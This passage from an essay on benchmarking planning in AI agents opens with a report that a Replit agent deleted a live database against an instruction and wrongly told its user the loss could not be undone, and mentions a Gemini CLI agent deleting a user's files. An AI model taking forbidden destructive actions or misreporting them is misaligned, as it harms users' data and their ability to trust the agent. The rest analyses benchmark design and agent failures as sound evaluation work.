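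So the agent was wrong to tell Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone. If Lemkin had believed it, the loss might have become permanent. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the incident, thought it lucky that Lemkin ignored the advice. The same post describes a second case, a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

According to the documentation, a rollback also discards everything that happened after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. The agent would then have no record of the deletion.

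When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model produced it afterwards. The incident does show that an agent can make a call that an instruction in its context forbids. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. These changes restrict what the agent can touch and reduce the damage from a bad call, but they don't make the agent better at choosing its calls.

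Somebody who graded the project after the rollback would have found a complete database.

### Long software tasks

Terminal-Bench gives agents a command line and a task from one of several fields. The agent may have to hand in a repaired database, a formal proof, a compiled program or a design for a machine part. Version 3.0 began with 74 tasks. When the agent stops, software copies its files to a separate container and grades them there, which makes tampering with the grading harder.

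| Model (agent software) | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | not reported | 34.4 |
| Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 78.4 | 20.8 |
| Grok 4.5 (Cursor CLI) | 79.3 | 17.8 |

*Percentage of attempts that passed.*

Fable 5 is the same model in both columns. Its score fell from 84% to 34% because the organisers collected longer and harder tasks after finding that agents already solved many of the old ones. A success rate on long tasks therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the agent's ability. Both leading developers have since released stronger models.

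Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached nearly the same score, but Fable 5 wrote about twice as many tokens and took fewer actions. One explanation is that Fable 5 works more out in advance and GPT-5.6 Sol learns more by trying things. But output tokens include code as well as reasoning, so the totals can't confirm this. The difference matters a great deal to the question of planning, but the pass rate doesn't measure it.

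### Service tasks

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced the benchmark τ-bench in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow a written company policy and call tools that read and change a database. Karthik Narasimhan, one of the benchmark's developers, told SiliconANGLE (2024) that they grade each task by comparing the final database with the expected outcome. GPT-4o did best among the 12 models they tested, but succeeded less than half the time.

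Models have since come close to a perfect score on parts of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on a later version's telephone-support tasks, in which the customer can also use tools. Sierra then released a harder set called τ-Knowledge, in which the agent works for a bank and must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. In one task, the agent must also reject a claim the customer makes later that contradicts the policy. Sierra notes that skipping a step or taking the steps out of order leaves the database in the wrong state.

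In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of these tasks on a single attempt. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, according to ZenML. Artificial Analysis, which runs the banking tasks independently, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Its test conditions may differ from Sierra's, so the size of the rise is approximate.

Sierra also tried giving agents the relevant documents directly, but this raised the best score in March only to about 40%. Finding the rules was therefore an obstacle, but agents failed most of the tasks even without having to search. They still had to apply the rules to the customer's case and make the right tool calls in the right order, which is closer to planning than searching is. The figures don't show which of these steps caused the failures.

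The grading can be wrong too. Princeton researchers who rank agents report in their notes, *Benchmark*, that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. They also removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test. Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks. Before those corrections, an agent that planned perfectly could have failed some tasks, and a high score could have come partly from matching an incorrect answer key.

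### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent has an 80% chance of handling a request correctly and each attempt is independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

Pass@k is relevant when somebody can try several times, recognise a correct result and discard the rest, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. Pass^k measures whether an agent gets the same request right every time. A bank handling refunds needs that consistency because it can't issue several refunds to a customer and keep only the correct one.

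Neither figure can be calculated from an average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent with an even chance of solving each of ten tasks has the same average success rate as one that always solves the same five and never solves the rest.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
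| Always solves five, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of single attempts at τ-Knowledge. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded on all four attempts at only 2% of them. The reported figure is 20.6%, so the model must have succeeded quite reliably on some tasks and hardly ever on others. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 0.4%, and the reported figure is 9.3%.

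A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. In the Princeton group's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores higher for consistent outcomes (0.69) than one with 80.8% accuracy (0.65).

Reliable success is only indirect evidence of planning. A script can succeed every time without comparing possible outcomes, and a person who plans carefully can fail by misreading a number. But a high pass@k combined with a low pass^k suggests that something outside the agent, such as a test suite or a user, has been choosing the good attempts.

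### Good plans and bad clicks

A web agent that fails to book a table may have planned badly, or it may have planned well and clicked on the wrong button. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tried to separate these cases using 104 tasks on live websites. Their agent first divides the task into subgoals, then carries out each one by clicking and typing. If it can't complete a subgoal, it may revise the plan once.

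In a test of the clicking and typing alone, the agent was given plans based on human experts' annotations. GPT-5 nano, the best of three small models, completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. Bad subgoals can't explain these failures, unless the plans based on the annotations were wrong.

About 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. Of its attempts to open a web address directly, 32% led to addresses that didn't work, and 10.4% of its failures involved repeating one action more than three times. When the model had to write out an action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions. A benchmark that used the written format would make the same model look much worse at the task, even though its ability to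 plan hadn't changed.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. The evidence supports that for these models, but execution also involves planning. The human plans averaged about three subgoals and took about seven actions to carry out, so the model still had to work out how to reach each subgoal. An agent that keeps pressing a button that does nothing may have failed to read the page, or it may have wrongly predicted the button's effect, and predicting effects is part of planning at any level of detail.

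The study also compared the models' plans with the human ones. When GPT-5 nano planned in ordinary English, its plans included exact matches for 60.6% of the human steps. When it wrote its subgoals in a PDDL-like form, the figure rose to 67.7%, and the plans were shorter. After the agent had explored the website and revised its plan, the share of exact matches fell in both formats, but the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks. So similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a plan's quality, at least when the person wrote the plan without knowing what the agent would encounter.

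The researchers also used GPT-5 nano to judge whether attempts succeeded, including its own. They checked a sample of these judgments by hand, but errors in its judgments would affect every figure that depends on them.

### Four ways to write a plan

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, compared plan formats instead. They used WebArena, a sandbox of simulated websites, and picked 158 of its tasks that an agent without an explicit plan had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. One model then wrote a plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and the same model or another carried it out in at most 30 actions. The plan was a numbered list, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or a paragraph of prose.

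The success rate is the product of two factors. The achievement rate is the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs. Solved-task consistency is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. If an agent attempts three tasks five times each and solves only one of them, twice, its achievement rate is 1/3 and its consistency is 2/5. The product is 2/15, which matches its 2 successes in 15 attempts. Consistency can't fall below 20%, because a task counts only if at least one of its five runs succeeds.

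No format was best overall. GPT-4.1 mini did relatively well with prose, and Qwen 2.5 with checklists. The highest achievement rate, 10.7%, came from GPT-4.1 mini writing numbered lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out. Most differences between formats amount to a few tasks out of 158, so it is too early to rank them.

Agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once across all the set-ups. Zambrano and colleagues go too far in crediting planning with every one of these successes. Their reason is that agents without plans had never solved the tasks, but each task had almost 200 attempts with a plan and only 25 without. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail 25 times in a row about 60% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 200 attempts. The researchers also found that the number of unsolved tasks fell from 188 to 158 as they went from one run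 per model to five, and was still falling.

Luck can't explain all the results, though. With its own prose plans, GPT-4.1 mini solved about eight tasks, and it succeeded in 75% of its runs on them. An agent with a 2% chance of success would almost never do that. Something in the new set-up helped. The plan is the obvious candidate, but the researchers also removed the randomness from the model's choice of actions, which by itself makes runs more alike. Running the same agent with an empty plan would have shown how much the plan contributed.

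### The price that kept falling

Zambrano and colleagues tested agents that wrote a new plan before every action. One agent had to reduce a product's price by 10% on a shop's administration page. It calculated the new price correctly and typed it in. But instead of saving the change, it reduced the new price by 10%, and kept reducing it until it reached the 30-step limit. Something similar happened when the task was to increase a price.

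The agent's arithmetic and first action were right, but the goal depended on the original price, which the agent had just overwritten. The current price and the instruction to cut it by 10% aren't enough to tell whether the cut has already happened. The agent needed to use its history, or to work out the target once and write it down. It could then safely repeat "set the price to $90", whereas repeating "cut the price by 10%" twenty times turns $100 into about $12.

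The agent never saved its work, so the product's price in the shop didn't change. If the page had saved every entry automatically, the same actions would have cut the price to almost nothing. The agent would have failed the task and received the same score either way.

Another agent in the study had to find the walking time between two universities. It entered the places and the means of travel but never pressed "Go". Its plan recorded that step as finished, so it waited for the results until it ran out of turns. Both agents had sensible plans but failed because they lost track of which parts they had carried out. Making a new plan at each step gave them more opportunities to make this mistake.

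The 30-step limit ended both episodes, but some deployed agents have no such limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Their program analyses code without running it, so it can find a missing limit but can't detect that an agent has stopped making progress.

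### Space missions and specialised solvers

Scheduling satellites requires searching through many competing arrangements, which web tasks rarely require. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five kinds of space-planning problem. The agents ran in Claude Code, with tools for querying orbits and staging actions. They could also write their own Python programs and had up to two hours per case.

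| Problem | Measure | Best conventional solver | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the antennas of the Deep Space Network | Unmet share of requested time (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Observing the same places repeatedly | Average gap in hours (lower is better) | 13.65 | 18.83 |
| Photographing whole regions | Area covered | 3% | 11% |
| Photographing places from two angles | Places covered | 0% | 18% |
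| Relaying signals between ground stations | Time connected | 0% | 7% |

The conventional solvers did better on the two problems that mostly require a thorough search through possible schedules. The agents did better on the other three, which required understanding how actions depend on each other. For example, a satellite has to photograph a place twice from suitable angles within a limited time to produce a three-dimensional image. The simple solver chose one good photograph at a time and never completed a pair, while successful agents wrote scripts that searched for pairs.

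The agents were compared with solvers of uneven strength. For the antenna problem, the 0.30 comes from earlier work in which the solver needed about 20 hours. For the other four problems, Wang and colleagues wrote simple solvers, didn't tune them carefully and stopped them after about 20 minutes. The agents' three wins therefore show that they could handle unfamiliar problems, but not that they would beat a specialist's program.

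To connect two distant ground stations, most agents looked for a single satellite visible from both, which the Earth's curvature usually rules out. DeepSeek V3.2 found no such satellite and concluded that the task was impossible. Kat Coder Pro relayed the signal between satellites and made a connection in two of its five cases. DeepSeek had the same tools, so it failed because it didn't come up with a relay.

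When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to photograph regions by satellite, it laid out strips for the satellites to follow without checking which way the satellites flew. In one case it covered nothing. The researchers reran that case in Claude Code's planning mode, with a hint to think about how to divide up the regions. This time the model used general knowledge, without looking up the actual flight paths, to work out that the satellites travel roughly north to south. It aligned the strips accordingly and covered 8%. A single rerun with a hint proves little, but it fits the earlier finding that models can often write plans that they don't make when asked only for the next call.

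The agents that completed pairs of photographs searched with scripts they had written themselves. They fall somewhere between a model that plans and a model that uses a planner someone else wrote.

### What a final score leaves out

If an agent refunds the wrong customer, notices and reverses the payment, the database may still end up in the correct state. A comparison of final states would then pass both this agent and one that made no mistake. Checking each call against a formal model would distinguish them, but most service and web benchmarks don't have such a model.

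A bad decision can also turn out well even if the agent never corrects it. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled a robot that had to carry every object in a room to one table. The model once had the robot set down a box without checking the table again, although it had been adding objects there. The box landed safely because the table still had plenty of room, but on a fuller table the same decision could have caused a collision.

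Final scores can also understate an agent's planning ability. GPT-5 nano scored 36% on the web tasks when given plans written by people, so its failures don't show that it couldn't plan the tasks.

Most of these benchmarks also contain few impossible tasks. Terminal-Bench tests each task with an agent that already has a solution, to make sure the task is well defined. This is sensible quality control, but it means that an agent is always right to keep trying. Service tasks sometimes require the agent to refuse a request. The correct final database is then often the unchanged one, so a check that only compares databases would also pass an agent that did nothing because it was confused.

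The robot experiments included a few impossible commands. When the robot was told to fly to Paris, it explained that it couldn't fly and that Paris was far outside its operating area. It also declined to do a somersault, but then offered to drive in patterns it couldn't manage. These cases were easy because the robot could rule out each command from the description of itself, without having to work out that a series of individually possible actions would never reach the goal.

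### When success is evidence of planning

A defender of agents could accept all these points and still argue that success on long, new tasks is itself evidence of planning. Suppose a task needs 50 correct choices, each from ten plausible options. As with the combination lock, an agent that chose blindly would never finish in time, even if it could undo every mistake. If the task is new, the agent can't have memorised the whole answer. And when people complete a complicated project, we routinely credit them with planning without examining what happened in their brains.

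This argument rules out luck and memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out an agent that is good at each step and whose environment shows it what to do next. In software, a failing test shows the agent what to fix, so the 50 choices become 50 small problems, many of which resemble something in the training data. The agent can finish the project without considering more than the next repair. The retry formula also shows that even a mediocre agent can finish most tasks if it can retry after almost all of its mistakes. High scores on tasks like Terminal-Bench's therefore show a great deal of competence and count towards the behaviour test, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent compares possible futures.

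Several measurements would help to separate the two readings.

| Measurement | If the agent looks ahead | If it reacts well in a forgiving environment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tasks with no way to undo a change | A small drop in success | A large drop |
| Include tasks where the obvious first action is possible but rules out the goal | The agent usually avoids it | The agent usually takes it |
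| Pair each task with a nearly identical impossible one | It completes one and declines the other | It keeps trying, or declines both |
| Let a reliable program carry out the model's complete plan | Success stays high or rises | Success falls, because the plan needed corrections along the way |
| Invent tools whose rules resemble nothing published | A small drop | A large drop |

None of these tests is decisive alone. An agent that relies on excellent habits instead of looking ahead would also do well without an undo button, and an agent that looks ahead would still fail if it misunderstood the new tools. Experimenters should therefore record illegal steps and repeated success for each condition, as well as the final score.

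The robot study gives a small example of the second measurement. The robot had to go to table 3, pick up a box and bring it to table 2. It wasn't allowed to put anything on a table it hadn't looked at, and it couldn't look at a table while holding a full box without spilling the contents. If it had followed the instruction in the order given, it would have been stuck holding a box it couldn't safely put down. Instead, it went to table 2 first, looked, and then fetched the box. Lima and colleagues had described the restrictions in the prompt and supplied worked examples of planning, and they report no success rate. Still, the detour made sense only because the robot would have to put the box down on table 2 several actions later.

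A similar test for software agents could be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could give an agent two versions of the same database job, changing only whether the tool descriptions mention a backup, and count how often it runs `check` before `delete`. An agent that takes the consequences into account should check more often when there is no backup. If it checks equally often in both versions, it may be following a habit. Testing an agent that always checks would require making each check slow enough that skipping it is reasonable when somebody can restore the data.
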